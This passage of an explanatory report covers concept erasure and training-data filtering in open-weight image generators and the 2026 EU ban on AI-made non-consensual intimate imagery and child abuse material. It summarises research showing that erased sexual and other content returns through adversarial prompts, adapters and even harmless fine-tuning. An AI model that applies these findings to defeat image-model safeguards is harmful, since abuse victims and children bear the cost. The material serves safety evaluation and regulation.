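| ESD-x | 10.9% |
| SelfD | 9.6% |
| AC | 4.0% |
| SPM | 1.3% |

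MACE's result looks less impressive because the method also made ordinary pictures worse. Its FID (lower is better) was 51.24, against 17.77 for ESD-u, and its pictures matched their prompts less well than those of any other method. Part of its apparent strength may come from a general loss of ability to generate images. AdvUnlearn's result is more encouraging, although it took the longest to train and no longer led on image quality. The main experiments tested only prompts, so they provide little evidence about what happens when someone trains an erased model further.

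### Deliberate retraining

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) measured how reversible erasure is. They used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried two kinds of short training designed to restore what each erased model had lost. For objects, they measured how often an image classifier recognised the erased object in the model's pictures.

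| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After first kind of retraining | After second kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

One kind of retraining returned the ESD model to its original level. The UCE model recovered less completely, but UCE had also erased less. The paper's text in one place gives 59% where its table has 48.8%, but the table's figure matches the average of the results for the ten objects.

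Liu and Zhang timed retraining for only one object, a cassette player, and it took less than seven minutes on a single high-end home graphics card. The timing is a rough guide at best, because even the original model drew recognisable cassette players only 7% of the time. Still, it suggests that computing cost would deter very few people.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the erased abilities had remained dormant in the weights. Their results fit that explanation, but retraining can also teach a model something new. For art styles, one kind of retraining raised the similarity score to about three times the original model's level, which suggests that the model was learning the style from its new examples as well as recovering it. A clearer test would give the same training to a model that had never learned the content and compare how quickly each model came to produce it. The distinction matters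 more to a researcher who wants to know what is left in the weights than to a victim, since the user ends up with a model that can produce the content either way.

A newer experiment comes closer to what people do with downloaded models. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by training a small adapter on pictures in the style of Van Gogh, leaving the erased weights untouched. AdvUnlearn kept the style out of 92% of test images before the training and 72.5% afterwards. After the training, ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune kept it out of between 1.5% and 18.5%. CeFlune, the paper's own method, fell from 99% to zero. The paper presents this as potentially useful if a developer later wants to reverse an erasure, but it would be a serious flaw in a safeguard against abuse.

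The amount of training needed to undo an erasure also varies. In the baseline tests of *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), erasure by the cross-attention version of ESD lasted about four times as long as erasure by ESD-u. The paper attributes the difference to ESD-u changing the same weights as ordinary fine-tuning, which lets later training directly reverse the erasure. But Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase nudity, and the wider edit that makes it more thorough against prompts may also make it easier to undo by training.

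Receler resisted retraining best in those tests. Like AdvUnlearn, it trains against adversarial inputs, so that kind of training may also give some protection against fine-tuning. Erased objects came back with less training than erased styles, which the paper attributes to the network storing styles more diffusely. It is not obvious whether nudity is more like an object or a style.

### Harmless fine-tuning

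People often fine-tune open models for lawful purposes, such as drawing fantasy landscapes or their own pets. If fine-tuning brings erased content back, a user with no bad intentions could create and share a model that has lost its safeguard.

In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues tested this with seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. In the celebrity test, they erased 100 celebrities from the model and then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. In the object test, they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on other objects. Another test covered images of violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, but not nudity. The table shows how often version 1.4 produced the erased content before and after fine-tuning.

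| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Violence, hate, harassment and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
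| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

After fine-tuning on pictures that showed none of the erased people, ESD lost almost all of its effect on celebrities, while UCE lost almost none. When Suriyakumar and colleagues trained an adapter on a UCE model instead of fine-tuning it more heavily, none of the erased content returned. They suggest that UCE is stable because it ties the erasure directly to a word. That suits a name better than a broad idea, and even before fine-tuning, UCE let through about two-thirds of the violent and hateful content.

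The experiments on deliberate retraining show that UCE also loses its stability when someone tries to undo the erasure. A developer could accurately report that a UCE model withstands ordinary fine-tuning, even though someone who wants the content back could quickly retrain the model to produce it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the accidental return of erased content, based on a simplified diffusion model. They treat the erased ability as a set of directions in the space of possible weights. Fine-tuning pushes the weights in directions of its own. If the two sets of directions overlap, training on the new pictures also rebuilds some of the erased ability. Their lower limit on the size of the push into the erased directions is:

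push ≥ 2 √(1 − αₜ) √γ

Here γ (gamma) measures the overlap between the two sets of directions, and αₜ is the share of the original image's signal left after adding noise. The guaranteed minimum push is zero when there is no overlap, and it grows as the overlap or the noise increases. With αₜ = 0.75 and γ = 0.04, the minimum is 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. If γ rises to 0.16, the minimum doubles to 0.4. Pictures of other celebrities probably overlap heavily with pictures of the erased ones, because all of them depend on the ability to draw faces. Real image generators are much more complicated than this model, so the formula explains a tendency but cannot predict how quickly a particular generator will fail.

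After fine-tuning, erased content sometimes came back without anyone asking for it. For example, a request for an airplane could produce a car, even though the researchers had erased cars. Four of the seven methods, including UCE, had this problem in at least one test. A similar failure with nudity would show it to ordinary users who had chosen the model to avoid it.

Other researchers report similar results with training data less related to the erased content. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025) reports that erased concepts return even after fine-tuning on general or unrelated prompts. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models erased with leading methods can return almost to their original level of harmful output after training on entirely harmless data.

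One remedy, proposed in *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), is to keep the safeguard in a separate adapter, which the user removes before fine-tuning and reattaches afterwards. This helps honest users, and companies that fine-tune models for customers on their own servers. It doesn't protect against a user who chooses not to reattach the adapter.

### Erasure built to survive fine-tuning

Most erasure methods train a model to behave well as it stands, with no regard for what later training might do to it. Li and colleagues designed ResAlign to take later training into account. While erasing harmful content, it simulates fine-tuning and penalises weights from which the harmful ability would return. Its training program tries to make this total as small as possible:

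H(θ) + α R(θ) + β [H(θ_FT) − H(θ)]

The weights are θ (theta), and θ_FT is the same weights after simulated fine-tuning. H is a score for harmful ability, where lower means less, and R measures damage to harmless pictures. The developer chooses α and β to set how much the second and third parts count. The part in square brackets is the harmful ability that fine-tuning brings back.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a model that do equally little damage to harmless pictures. In this invented example, fine-tuning raises version A's harm score from 0.1 to 0.8 and version B's from 0.2 to 0.3. An ordinary method selects A, which has the lower current score. With β = 1, ResAlign adds the increase to the current score, which gives 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for B. It therefore selects B.

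ResAlign assumes that fine-tuning finds the best weights close to the starting point. This lets it estimate how each change to the starting weights would affect the result of a long training run, which would take too much computing power to calculate exactly. It also varies the simulated data and training methods so that the model becomes resistant to more than one kind of fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues report that ResAlign kept models safer after fine-tuning than earlier methods, across several diffusion models and many datasets, training methods and settings. It also largely preserved the quality of harmless pictures and the ability to learn new subjects. It still worked when the fine-tuning data contained some harmful images, and against attacks designed with ResAlign in mind. This is the strongest evidence so far that erasure can survive some fine-tuning, which makes ResAlign especially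 relevant to accidental loss. Its simplifying assumption leaves more doubt about determined users, who can keep training until the weights are far from where they started.

Other attempts to make erasure harder to reverse have had mixed results. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced an early method to prevent relearning and showed that models built to resist adversarial prompts could still relearn erased content through malicious fine-tuning. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced an attack that reversed leading erasure methods and a new method, DiMUM, that resisted the attack better. Better resistance to one attack does not prove that the erasure is irreversible, despite the paper's title.

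*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents a method meant to slow relearning, but the theory behind it assumes a basic training procedure that few people now use for large models. When the researchers retrained Stable Diffusion with a common modern procedure, the method proved about as vulnerable as older ones. A defence that is sound against one way of training can therefore still leave a model exposed to another.

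### The evidence side by side

The percentages in the table below can't be ranked against each other, because the studies erased different things and counted them differently. Most of the retraining rates concern objects, art styles, celebrities or violence, and most come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Nudity might return more or less easily than these, and newer models might behave differently. Ranges cover the methods each study tested, except that Chen and colleagues' row includes only the nine methods that change the model.

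| Study | Erased content | Test | How often it still appeared | Did it cover open weights in a user's hands? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Objects and art styles | Ordinary prompts; learned inputs | 0–4%; 1–71% | Partly: used the weights but did not retrain them |
| Weng and colleagues | Objects | Ordinary prompts; inputs prepared with the erased weights | 15–27%; 56–95% | Partly: used the weights but did not retrain them |
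| Saha and colleagues | Objects | Detailed prompts | 23–35% | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Nudity | Adversarial prompts | 8–99% of the original model's total | No |
| Liu and Zhang | Objects | Deliberate retraining | 47–77% | Yes |
| *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* | One art style | Deliberate adapter training | 28–100% | Yes |
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | Celebrities | Harmless fine-tuning | 0.4–97% | Yes, for users with no wish to restore the content |
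| Li and colleagues | Unsafe content | Harmless and partly harmful fine-tuning | Less often with ResAlign than with earlier methods | Yes |

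## Open models filtered or safety-trained before release

In most of the erasure tests, researchers edited early versions of Stable Diffusion after Stability AI had released them. Some developers have tried to limit sexual content before release, either by filtering the training data or by training the finished model further. Their own accounts are the main source of information about what they did, and only some include figures.

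### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. The company again trained on pictures from the LAION-5B collection, but first removed those that scored high on LAION's NSFW ("not safe for work") detector, which estimates how likely a picture is to be sexual. In the test by Gandikota and colleagues, the filtered model produced a little over half as many images with exposed body parts as version 1.4 did. In the model card for version 2.1, Stability AI describes this kind of filtering as only a partial remedy.

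Users complained immediately. Creative Bloq quotes some who thought the choice should be theirs and one who said the filter reacted to "every other classical painting". People were also angry that the new model no longer imitated living artists and struggled to depict celebrities. According to Fortune (2022), Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said that only the loss of sexual content came from cleaning the data, and that the other changes came from how the new model encoded prompts. The complaints are therefore a poor measure of how the filter alone affected users.

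Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December, with what its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) calls "less restrictive dataset filtering". Many people who wanted sexual images had never moved to version 2. David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported a year later that version 1.5 was still the most popular model for making explicit images, because users disliked the more heavily filtered ones. Filtering a new model therefore doesn't restrict people who keep using an earlier, unfiltered model that is already public.

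According to The Decoder, Mostaque told critics that anyone who wanted sexual content could fine-tune the model to produce it, thereby conceding that users can undo the filter. He also said no critic had explained why a company should publish a model trained on both sexual content and pictures of children. A developer concerned about that combination might filter out lawful pornography to prevent child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

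### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Fortune (2023) reports that until late 2023, anti-abuse researchers believed image generators could produce child sexual abuse material only by combining adult pornography with harmless photographs of children. Thiel then searched the LAION-5B training dataset and found abuse images in it. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations validated 1,008.

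LAION, the German nonprofit that maintains the collection, withdrew it the same month. LAION-5B consists of links and captions, not pictures, so cleaning it meant deleting links. LAION (2024) describes doing this without opening any suspect image. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied hashes, short codes that identify a file. LAION compared about 16 million of these, and others from Thiel, with the hashes it had already calculated for the linked pictures, and removed 2,236 matching links.

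LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. That limit applies only to images that child-protection organisations already knew about, because unreported images aren't on any hash list.

The cleaned collection, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024 in two versions that differ in how strictly LAION applied its detector. One leaves out about 65 million pictures that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious captions. The other aims to exclude most sexual content, with a lower threshold of 0.45, and leaves out about 176 million pictures, or 3% of the original collection. LAION had also filtered the first release, and it now concluded that filters alone could not reliably keep CSAM out of a collection this large and urged other developers to use hash lists as well.

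Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel called for these "tainted models" to be withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway ML took down an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion at about the time the cleaned dataset appeared, but it could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

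### The combination problem

Image generators can combine concepts they learned from separate pictures, so even a perfectly cleaned dataset would have left the problem that researchers had worried about before Thiel's discovery. A model that has seen red cars and green apples, for example, can draw a green car. Creţu and colleagues similarly divide the American legal definition of CSAM into two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, and a model can learn each from lawful pictures.

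Ordinary family photographs can supply one of those parts. Human Rights Watch (2024) found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION's dataset, and warned that training on photographs of real children lets a model generate convincing images of any child. These pictures are legal, so hash lists of abuse material do not include them.

To prevent a model from combining children with sexual content, a developer has to leave at least one of them out of the training data. The most drastic option is to remove all pictures of people. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model trained this way, whose developers could not get it to draw a person, but few customers would want such a generator. Removing only sexual content leaves other pictures of people in the data, but the filter needs a definition of what counts as sexual. Removing children avoids that problem because the law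 sets a clear age limit, though software often misjudges age. Thorn and All Tech Is Human, two nonprofits, recommend removing children from any dataset that also contains adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

### How well filtering out children works

Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing images of children from training data would work, using a child wearing glasses as a lawful stand-in. The best of more than 20 automatic detection methods caught 93.9% of the images of children in a sample of about 10,000 pictures. At that rate, it would miss millions of such images in a collection of billions. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

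Researchers trained versions of Stable Diffusion from scratch on two collections, CC3M with 2.3 million pictures and LAION-Face with 34 million, each with and without a filter to remove pictures of children. About 7% of the pictures in CC3M show children, but the filter discarded 27% of the collection and still missed an estimated 9,800 pictures of children. It missed more than 500,000 in LAION-Face.

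People rated the resulting pictures, and the researchers used the ratings to calculate how many attempts a user would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The filtered models took between 7 and 12 attempts, depending on the training collection and how the researchers chose their prompts. Twelve attempts corresponds to a residual rate of about 23%, and seven to about 37%. Even a much lower rate can offer little protection on a private computer. By the same formula, a user would need about 1,000 attempts at a rate of 0.3%, but at five seconds per picture, the computer could finish them unattended in less than an hour and a half.

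Raters judged the children in the filtered models' pictures to be about seven years older than those in the unfiltered models' pictures, typically teenagers instead of young children. After the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, the gap shrank to about three years. The filtered LAION-Face model then needed no more attempts than its unfiltered counterpart, and the filtered CC3M model needed one more. Filtering also had no measurable effect on how well a user could train a model to reproduce a particular child's likeness.

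Creţu and colleagues simulated a perfect filter by choosing a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been trained, so the model could not have seen it. Prompts alone never produced the character. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses, which required the model to combine a new concept with one it had already learned. This result is more relevant to open-weight models than the results for imperfect filters, because better detection would not change it.

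The researchers propose judging a safeguard by the total time it costs an abuser:

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture, Q is the number of attempts needed, and t_max is the delay the developer wants. A company that runs a model on its own servers can focus on raising Q, because customers usually cannot alter the weights. Users of an open-weight model can lower Q again by taking a little time to alter the weights. Creţu and colleagues therefore argue that altering an open model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch. Existing ways of altering models take less than an hour on hardware that anyone can rent cheaply.

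Filtering children out of the training data also affected lawful pictures. The model trained on filtered LAION-Face was worse at drawing playgrounds, and prompts for "mother" produced older women. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but introduced others on CC3M.

The study has limits besides its use of a stand-in. Its models were trained on far fewer pictures than commercial ones, although the researchers expect filtering to be less effective on larger collections because more images of children would slip through. It also tested removing images of children, whereas Stability AI removed sexual content, so the figures for detection and attempts are of little use in judging that choice. The Pokémon experiment applies more widely because it concerns any content absent from a model's training data.

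### Black Forest Labs and the FLUX models

Black Forest Labs, a company based in San Francisco and Freiburg, develops FLUX, one of the most widely used families of open-weight image generators. It released the large FLUX.2 dev model in November 2025 and the smaller FLUX.2 klein models in January 2026. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the safeguards in unusual detail.

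Before training, the company filters several categories of nude and pornographic material out of its data, and it works with the Internet Watch Foundation to filter out known CSAM. This addresses the combination problem by removing sexual content while keeping images of children. After training, the company runs several rounds of targeted fine-tuning to suppress certain concepts, so that the model resists both written requests for abusive images and attempts to turn an uploaded photograph into one. Changing a trained model's weights for this purpose is concept erasure, although the company calls it post-training mitigation.

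Black Forest Labs also hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test the models at several stages. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some direct and some disguised, that asked the models to create and edit pictures. Human reviewers decided which results were potential CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Cinder ran the same tests on open models from other companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

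| Claim about FLUX.2 | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Filtering removed sexual content and known CSAM from the training data | None |
| Targeted training made the models safer than earlier versions | 77–98% fewer vulnerabilities |
| The models are safer than other popular open-weight models | More than 10 times fewer vulnerabilities |
| Ordinary moderation removes nearly all remaining vulnerabilities | None |
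| The safeguards are harder to undo than those of other models | None; the tests did not measure this |

The 77–98% figure compares the released models with earlier development versions. The company filters its data before training begins, so those earlier versions were presumably trained on filtered data too. If so, the filter left a good deal for later training to suppress, which fits what happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0.

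Both figures are relative, and the company's chart also shows each model's failure rate relative to that of the worst model tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. A 90% reduction could take a model's failure rate from 50% to 5%, or from 5% to 0.5%, and a regulator might treat those two models very differently. The comparison with rivals is still useful because it used the same tests for every model, which the erasure studies did not. It suggests that a developer can greatly reduce misuse through prompts while remaining competitive on quality.

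Black Forest Labs acknowledges that Cinder's evaluation could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning or adapters, and says only that it expects its safeguards to be harder to circumvent than those of other models. Yet Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the model card for one of the smaller versions, recommends that model for fine-tuning and adapter training. The page shows more than 229,000 downloads in a month. In the studies of erased models, even harmless fine-tuning often brought erased content back, but the company did not directly test its safeguards under the use it designed this model for.

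Outsiders also cannot use a description of the method to work out how durable the suppression should be. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers disclose, found no paper, training code or list of data sources for FLUX.2 dev.

#### What the licences require

Licence terms vary by model. People who use FLUX.2 dev or the 9-billion-parameter klein models under the non-commercial licence must run content filters or review the output. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* set a similar condition for paying customers. The company only encourages filters for the 4-billion-parameter klein models, because it released them under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with almost no limits on use.

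The card for the 4-billion-parameter base model lists forbidden uses, including exploiting minors and making NCII, but also says that nothing in the card restricts the licence, so the list appears to be guidance rather than a binding condition. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026) extends the company's rules to modified versions of its models, which gives it grounds to complain about any abusive adapter it finds. The company says it looks for such violations and sends takedown requests. A licence cannot stop someone from violating it in private, but it can matter to a business that wants to keep its right to use the model and to a host deciding whether to remove an upload.

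#### The newest releases

Black Forest Labs announced an open-weight successor to FLUX.2 on 15 October 2026 (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). It can create pictures and edit them using up to ten reference images, and it runs on a home graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. One of its two versions is again meant for fine-tuning, and tools for training adapters were available from the first day. The FLUX.2 test results may not apply to it, because it is a different model with different training data.

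Black Forest Labs' most recent generator is less open. According to *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (3 December 2026), the company offers the model through its own service and invites businesses to license the weights and fine-tune them. Licensing the weights under contract at least lets the company know who has them.

### Filtering compared with later erasure

For a model that already exists, erasure is far cheaper than retraining on filtered data. The gap is smaller for a company about to train a new model, because it will pay for the training anyway and filtering is the only extra expense. Filtering is still expensive. Creţu and colleagues needed eight high-end processors for nine days to check LAION-Face, and they estimate that checking two billion pictures would take a single processor about ten years. A large company can divide that work among many machines, but a volunteer project may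 not be able to afford them.

Filtering training data should be harder to undo than erasing content later, because a user has to train the model on something new instead of restoring what it had already learned. There is little evidence for this, though. Fine-tuning enabled Stable Diffusion to generate a character that was not in its training data, and it also restored objects that researchers had erased. Those experiments used different content and amounts of training, so they cannot show which safeguard takes more effort to defeat. The difference would matter most for small-scale misuse, because committed offenders can share altered models, so only one of them has to do the fine-tuning.

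The two safeguards also leave different records. A developer that filters can document which detectors and hash lists it used, what thresholds it set and how many pictures it removed. LAION published this information, and because its dataset was open, Thiel could find what its original filters had missed. Companies with private datasets usually disclose much less. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the official form has a section on removing illegal content. In Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers FLUX 3, that section contains one sentence on preprocessing, deduplication and filtering, and a link to a company policy. The form does not require more, and expressly allows companies to keep the details of their practices private.

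The results of erasure are easier to document than those of filtering training data. A developer can save the model before and after erasure, run the same prompts through both versions and report the difference. Measuring a filter's effect this way would require training a second model on unfiltered data just for comparison. Anyone who downloads the released weights can test how often the model fails, but measuring the effect of erasure also requires the earlier version. An inspector trying to verify the 77–98% reduction for FLUX.2 would have to ask Black Forest Labs for models it chose not to release, then find a lawful way to test them.

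## The European Union ban and its safeguard test

On 2 December 2026, a European Union ban took effect on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It covers tools built for that purpose and general image generators whose developers have not provided adequate safeguards. Concept erasure could help a developer pass this safeguard test, but how much it helps depends on a few phrases in the law that no court has interpreted yet.

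### Origin, scope and fines

Members of the European Parliament initiated the ban. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, writes that the largest wave of public attention followed the use of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Early in 2026, its users made large numbers of sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, including children. The EU was then revising its AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, mainly to relax or postpone some of its duties. In May, negotiators for Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to add a ban, as Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July.

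The ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent to that particular use of AI. Point (bb) covers CSAM as an existing EU directive defines it, regardless of consent and even if the child is not a real person. An exception applies where national law gives someone a right to make the material. Recital 13 extends this exception to some safety testing.

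Recital 12, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the EU law, describes what point (ba) does not prohibit. Nude pictures of invented adults remain lawful, as do cartoonish bodies, unrealistic artistic nudes and realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts. People may also brighten an existing intimate photograph or change its background, because neither edit exposes more of the body. A developer who erases all nudity from a model therefore removes much that point (ba) permits. Developers have little alternative when editing the weights, because a model cannot detect whether anyone has consented.

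Article 5 prohibits placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The ban on use applies only to people who set out to make the prohibited material, so someone who gets such a picture by accident has not broken it. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, writes that the ban now applies to private individuals too. That is doubtful, because the AI Act calls the user of a system a "deployer" and defines the term to exclude anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A court might decide that making sexual images of a colleague is not purely personal, and making them may be a crime under other laws anyway. But the ban applies most clearly to the companies that supply the tools.

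The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the higher figure is the limit for most companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized businesses. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000. The EU also lowered some AI Act fines for "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown the small-business category, but not the fine for this ban. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could therefore face a fine of up to €35 million, or 35% of its turnover, although the AI Act requires penalties to be proportionate.

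National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Black Forest Labs published the training summary that the AI Act requires for general-purpose models, so the AI Office would probably handle a case about a complete FLUX system from that company. A national authority would usually handle a nudifying app that someone else built on FLUX. In Germany that authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

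### When a developer breaks the ban

A developer does not break the law simply by releasing a model that can draw naked people. Recital 12 states that the ban should not stop developers from building image-making abilities at all. Under paragraph 1a of Article 5, a regulator would work through a case roughly as follows:

1. If the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material, the ban applies.
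2. If it has another purpose, the regulator considers whether such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that a user can get without a significant technical modification. If it is not, the ban does not apply.
3. If it is, the ban applies unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that people observe or report.

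The AI Act determines a system's intended purpose from the developer's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. An app that promises to undress people in photographs is therefore banned on the basis of its stated purpose alone. Forbidding that use in the licence would probably not exempt a product whose other materials encouraged it. Paul Weiss (2026), a law firm's summary of the new rules, describes similar reasoning in the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, which say that a blanket clause against certain uses does not settle how the law classifies a system. Those guidelines concern a different part of the Act, but developers face the same temptation to rely on licence terms here.

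If a developer intends a model for intimate pictures of real adults who consent to them, Recital 12 calls for distributing the system in a way that can reliably collect and prove that consent. A website could ask the person in the photograph to confirm their identity and agree. A developer can't make this check when anyone can download and copy the model file, so an open release of a model meant for this use would be difficult to defend.

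Most developers of open image generators have no such intention, so their cases depend on what users can foreseeably do. The Regulation sets no percentage at which an outcome becomes "reproducible". A generator that undresses a person whenever a user uploads a photograph and types an ordinary request plainly meets the description. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the watchdog AI Forensics found this behaviour in seven of nine leading image tools on one hosting site. A single picture that nobody could produce again would not count. Models that still produce such images at a low rate fall between these two cases, and a user running one on a private computer can keep trying.

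The legal effect of erasure depends on how well it works on a given model. If it works well enough that users cannot get the material without significantly modifying the model, the ban does not apply and the developer does not have to prove that the safeguards were adequate. If users can still get the material easily, the regulator has to judge erasure together with the developer's other safeguards.

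### What makes a safeguard adequate

The European Union gives examples of safeguards in recital 12. Concept erasure is not among them, but the list begins with "could include", so unlisted methods may still qualify. Most of the examples suit a company that runs its own service much better than one that publishes weights.

| Safeguard in recital 12 | What happens once a user has the weights |
|---|---|
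| Data cleaning | Its effect stays in the weights, though the user can train the missing content in |
| Refusal training | Its effect stays in the weights until further training changes them |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | The user can leave them out |
| Runtime prompt guardrails | The user can leave them out |
| Content classification and filtering | The user can leave it out |
| Usage restrictions | They remain as licence terms, which the user can ignore in private |
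| Abuse detection | The developer learns only of misuse that surfaces elsewhere |
| Notice and action | The developer can contact hosts and publish a new version, but cannot change private copies |

Paul Weiss advises companies to look at data filtering, refusal training, classifiers and the review of finished pictures. For an open-weight model, only data filtering and refusal training act on the weights themselves. Refusal training is the most similar to erasure. The term usually describes training a chatbot to decline a request in words. An image model can't decline in words, so developers train it to produce something else, as ESD does. A developer could reasonably argue that erasure is the image generator's form of refusal training.

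Using a method from the list is not enough, because Recital 12 treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited material in each specific case. Newer methods have overtaken ESD and UCE, so a developer who chose either for a release in 2027 would have trouble calling it state of the art. Even the newest method might not qualify if only its inventors have tested it. A developer who has only counted the nude pictures that ordinary prompts produce has demonstrated little, because erased models that passed such tests often failed when researchers prepared other kinds of input or trained them further.

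Article 5 and the recital also set slightly different standards. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. A developer whose erased model still produces the material in 2% of attempts would rely on the recital. A regulator could answer that a safeguard that fails once in 50 attempts is not reliable when a computer can make hundreds of pictures an hour. The two texts are consistent if "reliably" means dependable enough for the circumstances, but that standard is harder to meet for an open-weight release because nobody limits the number of attempts.

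Circumvention raises a similar problem because the recital and the article treat it differently. Under the recital, the developer has to allow for foreseeable ways around the safeguards that need no significant technical modification. The article applies the limit on technical modification to how a user gets the material, and its wording on safeguards refers more broadly to "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A strict regulator could therefore argue that developers must prepare even for determined retraining, because it is foreseeable. The recital supports a narrower reading, which is also more sensible because no known method can protect a downloadable model against unlimited training.

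### Adapters and "significant technical modification"

Retraining most of a model's weights on a large new collection of pictures is almost certainly a significant modification, while deleting a runtime filter almost certainly is not, because it leaves the model itself unchanged. Loading a ready-made adapter falls between the two, and is one of the easiest ways for an ordinary user to restore erased content.

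The argument against calling the addition of an adapter a significant change is that the user does very little. He downloads a small file and loads it alongside the model, which takes no training and little technical knowledge. Popular programs for running image generators support adapters as a normal feature, and some developers release models specifically so that people can make adapters for them. A change that the developer invites and the software makes easy is hard to describe as a significant piece of engineering.

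A developer could reply that the user's few clicks rely on much more work by whoever collected the pictures and trained the adapter, which adds new weights that change what the model can draw. The article also refers to outcomes that result from the system's own design, training, architecture, capabilities or features. If an ability comes entirely from someone else's adapter, the developer's system did not produce it. This argument is stronger for a model that never learned to draw nudity than for an erased one, where the adapter may only reactivate what the developer left in the weights. In practice, it may be impossible to tell these two cases apart.

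The Commission has already set a numerical threshold for modification elsewhere in the AI Act. CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that someone who modifies a general-purpose model may take on its developer's duties, particularly if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 took well over 100,000 hours of graphics-processor time, so a third of that would be tens of thousands of hours. Liu and Zhang restored one erased object in less than seven minutes on a home graphics card. By that measure, no adapter and hardly any fine-tuning would ever be significant, and almost every erased model in the published tests would remain within reach of the ban. But the threshold would be a poor guide here, because it determines when a second developer takes on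 duties, not how easily a user can misuse the first developer's work. A change can also take little computing power and still demand skill that few people have.

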